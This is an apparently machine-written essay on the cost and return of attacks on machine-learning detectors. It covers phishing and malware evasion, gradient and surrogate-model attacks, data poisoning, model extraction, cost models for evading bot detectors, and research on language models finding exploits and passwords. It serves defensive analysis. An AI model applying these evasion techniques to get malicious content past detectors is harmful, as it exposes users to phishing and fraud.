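# Attacker cost and return on investment as a guide to which attacks on machine learning matter

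## Attacks on machine-learning detectors and what they cost an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Biggio (2025) dates the first work to 2004–2006 in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote on the history of the field. The subject became popular after 2013, when researchers found that a neural network could mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Thousands of papers have followed, many of which present their results as a matter of security.

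Criminals constantly try to get past detectors, which are systems that use machine learning, usually with other components, to separate malicious from harmless inputs such as files, web pages, posts or network traffic. Many of the published attacks, however, need inside knowledge of the model, thousands of trial inputs or rare expertise. The cheapest-path claim, an argument from the economics of cybercrime, holds that attackers take the least costly route that achieves their goal, so costly attacks on models appear only when cheaper ones fail or pay less. If the claim is right, researchers and defenders should rank attacks by what they cost and return.

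### A phishing page and its detector

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or another trusted company to collect passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial detector for such pages. Several image classifiers each do one task, such as matching logos, comparing the page with the genuine one, or finding the boxes where a visitor types. The detector combines their results into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. It blocks or allows the page based on that score, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts, whose verdicts help improve it.

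The criminal sees almost nothing of this. To learn the verdict on a page, he would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page himself and wait to see whether it appeared on the blocklist. The model is also only one part of the system. Some detectors first check the input against a list of known bad patterns, so a page that would fool the model may be blocked before reaching it.

Evasion means getting the malicious page past the detector by any method, such as blurring the bank's logo. Researchers often mean something narrower, the adversarial example, which Apruzzese and colleagues define formally. Given an input x that the model labels correctly and a change ε, the altered input x + ε is an adversarial example if its true label stays the same but the model now gets it wrong. A phisher's altered page must also still deceive the victim.

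Poisoning means changing the data from which a model learns so that it later errs in the attacker's favour. A phisher might add pages with a certain background pattern, labelled "harmless", to the training data. A model trained on them could then pass any phishing page with that pattern. The amount of data needed can be small. In a presentation for the US standards agency NIST on attacks against generative systems, Vassilev put it at about 0.001 per cent of the training set, though this figure does not show how much an attacker would have to spend to get the data in.

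In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by sending it inputs, called queries, and learning from its answers. The phisher would submit many pages, record the verdicts and train his own model to reproduce them. Some attackers may want the copy for its own sake, but a phisher would use it mainly to test pages without anyone counting his attempts.

### Gradients, surrogates and knowledge of the target

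Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, set out an early gradient-based attack and tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their detector computes a number g(x) for each file x, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the file x that solves

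minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how far the new file is from the original and d_max is the most change the attacker can afford. The gradient of g tells him how the score changes with each feature of the file. The attack moves the file a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, pulls it back if it has strayed beyond d_max, and repeats until the score stops improving.

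This formula already accounts for cost indirectly, since Biggio and colleagues write that d should reflect the effort or expense of the changes. They also found that the descent could end among unusual files, where the detector's score is unreliable, so they added a term that draws the search towards known legitimate files. With this term, the attacker makes more changes but is more likely to succeed.

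An attacker without the gradient can search by trial and error. *PhishLang* (2024), a paper on a phishing detector that runs on the user's device, describes such a search, using 16 types of edit to a page's HTML that do not change how the page looks or works. In each round, the attacker makes variants of the best page so far, each with one more edit, and uses the detector's scores to choose the next starting point. The method needs a numerical score after every attempt, which the commercial detector described above does not give to outsiders.

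Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on how much he knows. With perfect knowledge, he has the features, the type of model and the trained model itself, so he can compute the gradient directly. With limited knowledge, as Biggio and colleagues define it, he knows the features and the type of model but has neither the trained model nor its training data. He then gathers similar data, labels it by querying the target if he can, and trains a surrogate model to use in place of the target while preparing the attack. With zero knowledge, he has to guess. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend these terms over the usual "white-box" and "black-box" because they found that the same kind of attacker was called "grey-box" in one paper and "white-box" in another. They add that the terms should cover the whole system, so someone who knows the model perfectly but doesn't know how the system prepares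 its inputs has only limited knowledge of the target.

### What an attack uses up

Attacker cost covers the money, computing, queries, skilled labour and time an attack takes, as well as lost accounts and the risk of being caught. Some of these are easy to price, such as the fees for registering web addresses. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) reports these fees for addresses generated to evade detectors that judge a page by its address. The median was about $11.99 a year. Addresses with endings such as ".xyz" or ".site" started at $0.99, and one cost $19,999.99.

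Other costs are harder to see. A query may be free to send, but it can lead the operator to close the attacker's account. Research most often leaves out labour. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that 57 per cent tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, though often without counting human time and expertise. Their study of an evasion competition suggests that query counts are a poor substitute for measuring that labour.

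The distinction between fixed and marginal cost matters as much as the total. A fixed cost is what the attacker spends once to develop an attack; a marginal cost is what he spends again on each further target or attempt. The $11.99 address is a marginal cost if every blocked page needs a new one. Suppose that an attack has fixed cost F and marginal cost c, succeeds with probability p and gains G at each success. Over n attempts the expected return is

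n(pG − c) − F.

Suppose a gradient-based tool costs $20,000 to build and $1 a page to run, while disguising logos by hand costs $100 to learn and $5 a page, and both are equally likely to succeed. Disguising logos by hand is cheaper below 4,975 pages, and the tool is cheaper above that. So the technique that costs more to develop can be the cheaper one for a large operation, or for anyone who rents the tool from its maker. The tool loses this advantage if the defender learns to recognise its output after 500 pages and the criminal has to build another.

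### Where the cheapest-path claim came from

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system that someone would want to attack if they were given a random input and could alter it only slightly. They found no compelling example, although well over fifty papers on defences had studied such an attacker. Spammers, phishers and malware authors build their inputs from scratch, and need only keep the message readable or the program working.

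In their best-known example, researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make an image classifier misread a stop sign, and that this might endanger self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over always works and needs no expertise and little effort, whereas the stickers need both and may fail against a car's actual software. The paper makes the same comparison for number plates, since a spray can make a plate unreadable in a photograph without the work of designing one that confuses the camera's software. It also points to cheque fraud, which flourished without any attack on a model. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and exempt earlier work on spam and malware from the criticism. Their contribution was to ask, of any proposed attack, whether someone with that goal would choose that method.

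Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, partly disagreed in a dissent printed in the paper. He thinks security depends on whether a model's errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A simple gradient method finds such errors reliably in most undefended models. If he is right, attacks that exploit a model's mathematics can take little effort once someone has worked them out, and the stop sign example applies less generally than it seems to.

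Two years later, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. They borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from a 1975 paper on computer security. By this measure, a defence succeeds if it makes an attack cost more than it is worth. They therefore asked that descriptions of an attacker compare the likely gain with the resources the attack needs.

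Apruzzese and colleagues reprint a Twitter exchange from 22 to 24 July 2022 about whether adversarial examples should be a priority. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the artificial-intelligence group at the security company Sophos, explained why they were not a first priority there. Biggio tended to agree, but thought automated search could still find blind spots in complex systems. Konstantin Berlin, the head of the group, asked why anyone should give priority to this attack when so many more common ones already got through. Biggio answered that all defences aim to make attacks harder, and that people should know when a model has not learned what they expect.

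Berlin wrote that cybercrime is a business and that the optimisation behind an adversarial example is "not the expensive part". The expense lies in engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious watermark, meaning no shared trait that would let a defender recognise them all. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the attacker to rewrite the generator, paying the fixed cost again each time. His experience of the work makes the bet plausible, but it is still a prediction, and it came from a company that sells the defence.

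Biggio's last reply, "It depends", was reasonable. The alterations, such as adding a section to a program file, also occur in legitimate software, so a defender cannot simply block every file that has them. He and his colleagues wanted to show that one approach, deep learning on the raw bytes of a file, was much less secure than it seemed, and had not claimed to beat a complete antivirus product. Their finding holds whatever criminals do, and a company choosing between designs would want to know it. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both sides had a point, and traced the disagreement to Berlin's words "at scale". A criminal who sends a million malicious files needs variety, while an intruder with one target may need only a single file that works once.

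Biggio had helped to organise a seminar on the security of machine learning that month at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, and the idea for the position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues arose shortly afterwards. The group, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, published the paper in December 2022 and presented it at the SaTML conference in February 2023. The paper treats economics as the main driver of security for both attackers and defenders, and asks researchers to estimate costs for both. The seminar did not produce a single view, though. Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists both this paper and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* among its results.

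### The premises and the evidence for them

The cheapest-path claim rests on four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Attackers want a result, and a defeated model is at most a means to it. The phisher wants passwords. Reports of actual cases bear on this, because they record what attackers did after they got through. Someone who sets out to steal a model is an exception.

2. Several routes give the same result. Observation of detectors in use can show this, and so can experiments. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigned a cost to each edit of a phishing page's features and searched for the cheapest set of edits that would get the page through. The median cost was 2 units, and over 80 per cent of the successful paths concentrated on three cheap surface features. The units are the researchers' own, however, and do not convert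 into dollars or hours.

3. Attackers compare costs and returns. Economic theory gives reasons to expect it, and prices in criminal markets help to test it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a single spam post earns so little that a spammer has to post in bulk, and cannot afford to imitate an ordinary user with care each time. They say this of most spammers, not all. A government or a person with a grudge may accept costs that no business would.

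4. Routes through the model's mathematics usually cost more. This calls for formal cost models and for experiments that put a price on attacks. It is also the premise most likely to change with time, since free software, a good surrogate or a rented tool can each remove much of the expense.

Logs that show few gradient-based attacks fit the claim, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. They would look the same if attackers did not know the techniques or if analysts could not recognise the results, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to prove how someone made an evasive page. What attackers do after a defence blocks their usual route is better evidence. If the claim is right, they will move to the next cheapest route, and will use gradient-based attacks only if those are the next cheapest.

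## How profit-seeking attackers choose between attacks

The cheapest-path claim assumes that attackers weigh what an attack costs against what it brings in. Economists and security researchers have worked out the implications of this assumption, which depend heavily on how many targets the attacker has.

For a route that reaches N targets, gains V at each success and costs m per target, with the chance of success p and the fixed cost F as before, the expected return, or profit, is

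N(pV − m) − F.

An attacker who wants money takes the most profitable route, or doesn't attack if every route would lose money. The most profitable route isn't always the cheapest, so "cheapest path" is a slightly loose name. It fits well when the routes bring in similar amounts, but poorly when a more expensive route succeeds much more often.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a phisher earns $20 from each page that gets past a detector. Simple edits, such as blurring a logo, cost $100 to develop and $1 a page to make, and 30 per cent of the edited pages get through. An attack built on a surrogate model costs $10,000 to develop and $1 a page to run, and 60 per cent of its pages get through.

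| Situation | Profit from simple edits | Profit from the surrogate attack | When the surrogate attack is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 5N − 100 | 11N − 10,000 | above 1,650 pages |
| The detector cuts the simple edits to 5 per cent | −100 | 11N − 10,000 | from 910 pages, where it starts to pay |
| The phisher rents the surrogate attack for $500, and simple edits still work | 5N − 100 | 11N − 500 | from 67 pages |

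A phisher with 1,000 pages would earn $1,000 from the surrogate attack but $4,900 from the simple edits, so he leaves the surrogate attack unused even though it works and is profitable. Once the detector stops most of the simple edits, they bring in only the $1 a page that they cost, and he has a reason to build the surrogate. A phisher with 500 pages would lose $4,500 by building it, so he gives up or looks for another victim, unless someone rents him the tool, in which case he earns $5,000.

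A costly attack on a model therefore becomes rational when the attacker works at a large enough scale, when a defence has made his simpler attack less effective, or when someone else has paid to develop the attack. The example may overstate the profits of large operations, because it keeps p fixed however many pages the phisher sends. The defender may learn to recognise the tool's output well before the 1,650th page.

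### Attacks that work but do not pay

Most people neglect basic precautions online, yet few seem to come to harm in any one year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by distinguishing the defences that targeted and mass attackers face. An attacker who targets one person needs to find only the weakest link in that person's security. A criminal who attacks a million people at once faces the sum of their efforts, because his return is averaged over all of them, including those on whom the attack fails. Many workable attacks are not profitable on average.

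Their example is a bank customer whose dog's name opens the account. Anyone who knows the name can get in, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. If, to use invented figures, each name takes $2 of someone's time to find and one in 10,000 opens an account worth $1,000, a criminal would spend $2 million to steal $100,000 from 100 people. Those people have a serious weakness, but nobody exploits it because the attack would lose money.

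Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* sorts attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as phishing by bulk email. In the formula, nearly all of that cost is in F. A non-scalable attack takes some work on each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to their number. Herley argues that most types of attack are non-scalable, because a single step that needs a person's attention for each victim is enough to make an attack non-scalable.

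The distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks does not closely match the one between simple and mathematical attacks. Once a phisher has a good surrogate model, software can alter every new page, so the attack is scalable. Disguising each page by hand is crude but non-scalable. An attack that requires a specialist to reconstruct each company's detector is sophisticated and non-scalable, and on Herley's reasoning it should be rare except against a few valuable targets.

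An attacker who puts work into each victim has to choose victims well. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this attacker needs victims' value to be visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. Herley later worked out how hard the search is. Let d be the share of people who would be profitable to attack, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the attacker needs an observable trait that is about T/d times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the trait has to be 500 times as common. For comparison, a mammogram, with decades of research behind it, is about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as one without.

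An attacker can target only the most promising few people, but he then misses nearly all the other profitable victims. In Herley's illustration, one person in 100,000 is profitable and one attack in ten must succeed. With the classifier Herley assumes, the attacker can pick out less than one per cent of the profitable victims. He also needs data on many past victims to learn what distinguishes them, but he can't collect it until he knows how to find them.

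The gain V is easy to overestimate as well. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by a route the bank cannot reverse. Each mule can receive one or two transfers before further ones start to fail. If a gang is short of mules, getting twice as many phishing pages past the detector gives it more passwords but hardly any more money, so attacking the detector would be a poor investment even if the attack worked perfectly.

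These arguments rest mostly on arithmetic, and the values that go into them change. Herley considered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, one possible way for criminals to make money, and thought it worked best on people without good backups. It has since become one of the most popular ways. The reasoning still holds, but a list of unprofitable attacks drawn up in the early 2010s would now be out of date.

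### Why attackers keep an old exploit

Attacks on flaws in ordinary software can be used to check the theory, because security companies record them in large numbers. According to research cited in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), public databases listed about 50,000 flaws, while attacks on the web used about 100. The paper attributes the gap to fixed costs. Writing a new exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) takes expertise and time, whereas disguising an old one takes minutes with the right software. A "work-averse" attacker therefore keeps using the old exploit until it stops earning enough.

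In their model, an exploit initially works on a share θ of N machines. Owners repair them at a rate λ, so that Nθe^(−λt) machines remain open after time t. A new exploit costs C and would raise the exposed share to θ′. The attacker earns r from each machine and discounts future income at a rate δ. His best time to bring in the new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ))(θ′ − θ)N ],

provided that the expression in square brackets is at least 1. C/r is the number of machines it takes to pay for the new exploit. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive, and less long if it opens many machines that the old one cannot reach. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens hardly any, so θ′ is equal to θ and he has little reason to write one.

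Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million machines for up to three years each. They looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. If the model is right, the later attack should usually use the same flaw as the earlier one, less often a flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version. Repeats of the same flaw dominated for every type of software. The full order held for plug-ins, but on servers the two rarer types were almost equally common. It took about 800 days before a machine's next attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) had already reported from the same source that an exploit lasts about two years before a new one replaces it.

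Part of this pattern may have other causes. Symantec could log only attacks that it knew how to recognise, which favours old ones. Some of the repeats probably came from worms, programs that keep spreading long after an attacker has chosen to release them. The researchers collected their data in July 2013, so the figure of 800 days describes criminals of that period.

Allodi and colleagues treat m, the cost of keeping an exploit in use, as negligible because disguising the exploit is so cheap. They warn that this assumption would need revision if defenders widely adopted techniques that recognised every variant of an attack, which is what makers of machine-learning detectors are trying to build. To the extent that they succeed, m rises for the old exploit, and better disguise becomes worth investing in. The data support the idea that attackers put off fixed costs, but they come from a time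 when getting past the detector was cheap.

### When a defender closes a route

Displacement means that attackers move to another method or target after a defence closes the one they used. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, model it as a repeated game. The defender faces several possible attacks, knows only roughly what each would cost the attacker, and decides each round which to block. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can block it in the next round.

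In their numerical example, the defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, each of the others costs $1,000 more than the last, and every successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows these costs exactly blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and suffers none. The defender can ignore the other 14, even if they are all technically possible, because the cheapest of them costs $26,000, which is more than the attacker can gain if his gain equals the defender's loss.

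A defender who is unsure of the costs often does better to wait. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must buy all his protection at the start chooses 12 defences and earns a return of 31.2 per cent. One who can add defences later starts with 9 and suffers an attack in 6.1 per cent of rounds, but earns 52.8 per cent because he learns from the attacks where to spend. With much greater uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to buy doesn't know where to begin, so he protects nothing and the attacker succeeds in every round. Waiting is reasonable when the losses are $25,000, but would be a bad choice if the first attack could ruin the defender.

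Böhme and Moore illustrate displacement with British payment cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Criminals still copied cards but withdrew the money at foreign cash machines that did not check the chip. They also moved to phone and online purchases, which did not require the physical card. The banks had foreseen some of this, but not how fast it would happen or how much they would lose.

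The fraudsters responded to the better defence by bypassing the chip rather than breaking it. Displacement leads to a more sophisticated attack only when every simpler alternative is less profitable, and the worked example left out other simple alternatives. Suppose the phisher can also send his links by text message, which the detector doesn't cover, for $200 in development and $2 a message, and succeeds a quarter of the time. He then earns 3N − 200 dollars from N targets. Once the detector has stopped his simple edits, a phisher with 1,000 targets earns $2,800 by text message, compared with $1,000 from the surrogate attack. The surrogate attack is more profitable only above 1,225 targets. A detector can therefore improve a lot without attracting attacks on its model, as long as criminals can reach the same victims some other way.

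### Rented tools and cheaper labour

Commoditisation is the sale or rental of an attack tool to many buyers, which spreads its development cost. In the worked example, 20 customers at $500 each would repay the $10,000. Each customer would break even with fewer than 910 pages and would not need to know how a surrogate model works. Criminals already rent out exploits for ordinary software.

Economic theory suggests that such tools should get cheaper still. In a chapter called *Economics*, Anderson explains that competition drives a product's price down towards the cost of making one more copy, which for information is almost nothing. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $1,600 in print, Microsoft then sold a rival on disc for $49.95, and Wikipedia is free. The price of an attack tool that several people can copy may fall in the same way. That prospect can discourage the first developer, who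 has $10,000 to recover and may lose his customers to a copy. He is safer if he runs the tool himself and charges for access. However he sells it, a defender who learns to recognise the tool's output can block all his customers at once.

Language models may lower costs for everybody. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, begin with a toy model:

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit).

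Carlini and colleagues use the same profit formula, with pV − m as the profit per exploit, N as the number of victims and F as the fixed cost of developing the exploit, to explain two habits of criminals. First, criminals attack popular software, because an exploit for a program with ten million users costs more to develop than one for a program with 10,000, but nowhere near a thousand times more. Second, they treat all victims alike. Many people would pay more to keep a particular secret than to recover their files, but finding that secret has taken a person's time, so ransomware locks everyone's files instead. If language models can develop exploits and find secrets cheaply, F falls for obscure programs and m, the cost per victim, falls for tailored attacks.

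To test the effect on F, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, with three serious flaws among them. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. They thought this too expensive for criminals, because rewards for reporting the same kind of flaw at companies with millions of users averaged only $501. The true cost was higher, because the $270 leaves out the researchers' time and the model could not produce working exploits.

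Their test of m used half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company. A conventional program found a little over 300 passwords in the emails for $1.50, while a language model found more than 600 for $60 to $100. They estimated that the language model was worth the extra money if a password would sell for more than 40 cents. A more expensive model inferred from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

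These prices are from early 2025. Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall, and pointed out that a small model already found passwords better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of its launch price. They judged the attack on extensions unprofitable, but much more capable models have appeared since, so that judgement is weak evidence about whether it is profitable now. They also didn't attack any machine-learning detectors. They only suggested, without testing it, that a language model could keep rewriting malware without following fixed rules that a defender might learn to recognise. Berlin of Sophos had called producing that kind of variety the expensive part, so if the suggestion is right, cheap AI labour would remove the cost he relied on.

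AI assistance would not necessarily make attacks on models more common, because it may instead make criminals very good at simple methods. In the worked example, if AI cuts both development costs to a tenth, the surrogate attack becomes the better choice above 165 pages instead of 1,650. If AI leaves development costs unchanged but helps the phisher make better simple edits, so that 45 per cent get through, the surrogate attack is the better choice only above 3,300 pages.

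Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a theory of when attackers start to use AI at all. In a simplified notation, the chance of a breach is

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D)],

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the extra power that AI gives the attack, and D is the strength of the AI defence. The attacker's AI can raise h, and it can also wear down D. Wearing down D is worth nothing if there is no AI defence to begin with.

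Suppose, using invented numbers, that q₀ is 20 per cent, h stays at 1, and the attacker's AI halves D. If D starts at 1, the chance of a breach rises from 11.1 to 14.3 per cent. If D starts at 40, the chance rises only from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. For an attacker who values a breach at $100,000, the improvement is worth about $3,200 against the moderate defence and $570 against the strong one. If the AI costs $1,000 to adopt, the attacker will adopt it only against the moderate defence. A company that comes to depend on a detector can therefore make attacks on that detector profitable until the detector becomes strong enough to make them unprofitable again. Bono believes that adoption now costs almost nothing and that attackers use AI whatever the defence, but the model cannot establish this and he offers no measurements of what attackers spend.

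### Criminals who misjudge or imitate

In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker knows what every attack would cost him, which few real criminals can know. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) objects to models in which the attacker knows everything about the target and can choose any method he likes. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study attackers' decisions, wrote that the factors behind those decisions remained unclear and unquantified.

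Experiments give the theory mixed support. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, had people compete over networks that fail if a single target falls. Under one set of rules, whoever spent more on a target was certain to win it, and theory predicts that attackers will strike one target at random. They did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Under the other rules, spending more only improved the odds, and theory predicts that attackers will spread their resources evenly across the targets. They still struck a single target almost 45 per cent of the time. Both contests were far simpler than a real criminal's situation.

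A defender of the theory can answer that few criminals need to make the calculation themselves. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own tools and mostly take them from a shared pool. The people who build and sell the tools have to think about costs, and their customers can copy whoever seems to be making money. Those who choose badly go broke or give up. This argument is persuasive for phishing and spam, where results come quickly and there are many people to copy, but less so for new attacks on models, because somebody has to profit from one before others can copy it.

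Ignorance can also be counted as part of F, since learning a technique takes time and money. The theory then still fits what criminals do, but it is less useful because it combines two reasons for avoiding an attack that lead to different predictions. If criminals avoid gradient-based attacks because they have calculated that the attacks are unprofitable, the attacks will stay rare until the costs or returns change. But if they have never learned the technique, a free program with clear instructions could make the attacks common within weeks.

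Habit is harder to distinguish from calculation. A criminal who uses the same exploit for two years may be waiting for the best moment to replace it, or may never have thought about replacing it. Both explanations fit the Symantec records about equally well. Both also fit Anderson's observation that patterns of cybercrime hardly changed during the 2010s, although phones replaced laptops and much of computing moved to the cloud. A sudden change in costs is a better test, because people acting from habit should be slow to react. The British card fraudsters reacted faster than the banks had forecast, which is evidence of calculation, at least among criminals whose income had just been cut off.

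### Attackers who want something other than money

Herley and Carlini and colleagues both restrict their arguments to criminals who want money. States want secrets or the power to sabotage, and activists want attention. One reply is that V can stand for whatever the attacker values. Allodi and Etalle show how this works for an attack in two stages on an industrial control system, such as the one that runs a power grid. The attacker first breaks into the office network and gets a share α of the total value V. He can stop there, or spend C₂ to reach the machinery, which succeeds with probability p₂ after a time t. Going on is worthwhile if

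p₂(1 − α)V e^(−δt) > C₂,

where δ again measures his impatience. In their illustration, V is 1,000, C₂ is 200, p₂ is 0.8 and δ is 0.8. If the office network already gives him half the value, the second stage is worth it only if it takes less than about 0.87 units of time. An activist who can make his point by defacing a website gets most of what he wants at once and has little reason to continue. A state can wait, so its δ is close to zero and it may spend months on the second stage.

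Like scale, high stakes can justify an expensive attack. Suppose an intruder has one target and one attempt, with the same two methods and costs as the phisher. The surrogate attack costs him $9,900 more and raises his chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, so it is the better choice if success is worth more than $33,000 to him. That is a small sum for a state that wants a military secret. He would still prefer a simpler method with the same chance of success, such as bribing an employee, and he may be able to try the simple edits several times if failure doesn't alert anyone. Bono similarly concludes that better detection pushes attackers with a great deal to gain towards simpler methods that are harder to notice, but does not make them give up the target.

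This reply makes the theory untestable if an analyst can always explain an expensive attack by saying that the attacker valued the result highly. The analyst has to estimate V from something other than the attack itself, such as the price of the stolen goods or the group's budget. This is often possible for criminals who sell what they steal, but usually not for a government or a person with a grudge. A defender who expects one of the latter attackers cannot dismiss an attack on the model just because a thief would find it too expensive.

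## Ways of measuring the cost of attacking a classifier

A profit formula requires a figure for the attack's cost. Researchers have proposed formal models that count some of what an attacker spends, and the choice of model can change which attack looks cheapest.

### The cheapest change to an input

The oldest models count what it costs to alter the input. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described the contest between a classifier and an attacker as a game with costs and utilities. A year later, Lowd and Meek worked with the minimal adversarial cost, the least an attacker can pay to turn a given malicious input into one that the classifier accepts, and studied how many queries he needs to get close to it. If c(x, x′) is the cost of turning input x into x′, the minimal adversarial cost of x is

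min c(x, x′),

taken over every x′ that the attacker can make and the classifier labels harmless.

The formula leaves open how to calculate c. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, use a transformation graph. Each point in the graph is a version of the input, and each arrow is a change that the attacker can make, labelled with its price ω. A series of changes costs the sum of the prices along its path:

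W(x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ) = ω(x₁, x₂) + ω(x₂, x₃) + … + ω(xₙ₋₁, xₙ).

In a graph of the attacker's options, each node is a version of the input and each arrow is a change the attacker can make. The minimal adversarial cost is the total cost of the lowest-cost path from the original input to any version that evades the classifier.

The main example is a detector of Twitter bots, or automated accounts. Online services at the time charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. Suppose a bot would pass as human with either 200 more likes, or 40 more retweets and one more reply. The likes would cost $5, and the retweets and reply would cost $3 together, so the minimal adversarial cost is $3 unless another path is cheaper.

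Finding the cheapest path can take a lot of computing. Even a toy graph with two features and up to 30 changes could contain 4³⁰ versions of an input, and checking one every nanosecond would take 36 years. Kulynych and colleagues therefore use the standard A* search method, which always explores next the version with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first evading version it explores is the cheapest. For a linear classifier, the estimate can be the distance from an input to the boundary where the verdict changes. With this estimate, the search explored up to 32 times fewer versions than a search without one.

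A much simpler search that keeps only the best version found so far did just as well when the sole aim was to change the verdict, so an attacker may not need sophisticated mathematics to find a nearly optimal change.

The minimal adversarial cost assumes that the attacker knows the model, but it leaves out the value of that knowledge. With full knowledge of the bot detector, an attacker needed to make 2.2 changes to an account on average. When Kulynych and colleagues tried the altered accounts on four other models trained on the same data, between 38 and 74 per cent evaded detection. They then altered the accounts until the original detector classified them as human with at least 75 per cent confidence. This took 3.9 changes on average, and between 84 and 100 per cent of the accounts then evaded the other models. An attacker who cannot see the model has to make similar extra changes to evade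 it reliably.

### Easy and hard starting inputs

Kulynych and colleagues also calculated the cost in dollars, assuming that the attacker could buy more tweets, replies, likes and retweets but not remove any. For 70 per cent of the bots, some purchase would change the classifier's verdict. The cheapest such purchase cost $35.70 on average and ranged from $0.02 to $281.60.

An attacker who can choose which accounts to disguise will pay less than the average. Suppose he owns five bots that would cost $0.02, $1, $5, $60 and $112.48 to disguise, which also average $35.70. If he needs only two, he can pick the cheapest and pay $1.02, whereas two at the average cost would be $71.40. He has to know which accounts are easy to disguise, but the detector's confidence is a good guide. Accounts that it was more than about 80 per cent sure were bots could seldom be disguised.

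The right figure therefore depends on how much choice the attacker has. A spammer with thousands of interchangeable bots can discard the difficult ones, so the low end of the cost range matters most. Someone who needs to save one established account has to pay the cost for that account, which may be far above the average.

The average can also mislead because it leaves out the accounts for which no purchase worked. When the researchers required 75 per cent confidence, only 19 per cent of the bots had a solution. The average cost rose to $57.60 because the task was harder, but the highest cost fell to $218.20 because the most expensive accounts had dropped out of the calculation.

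The minimum cost of an attack is its cost with the best method. It may be much lower than any real attacker's cost, because real attackers may use wasteful methods. Kulynych and colleagues studied classifiers that predict from encrypted traffic whether someone is visiting a censored website. A user can hide the visit by adding dummy packets. The researchers' search method needed 12 extra packets on average, while existing methods added up to 3,000.

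### Why the size of a change is a poor guide to its price

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write that researchers largely gave up calculating minimal costs after the discovery of adversarial images. They began to limit the size of the change instead, with a condition such as

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The Lp norm measures the size of the change an attacker makes to an input. Depending on p, the size is the number of features changed, the sum of the absolute changes, the straight-line distance or the largest single change. Measuring an attack this way makes some sense for a photograph, because people are less likely to notice a small change.

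The size of a change is a poor guide to how much money it costs the attacker, as the researchers' example of payment fraud shows. They estimate that a fraudster could change the type of device for $0.10 and the email domain for $0.20, but would have to pay about $20 for a different type of payment card. Changing the card therefore costs about 67 times as much as changing both the device and the email domain, even though it alters one feature instead of two. Size is also hard to measure for features such as device type, because it isn't clear how far an Android phone is from an iPhone.

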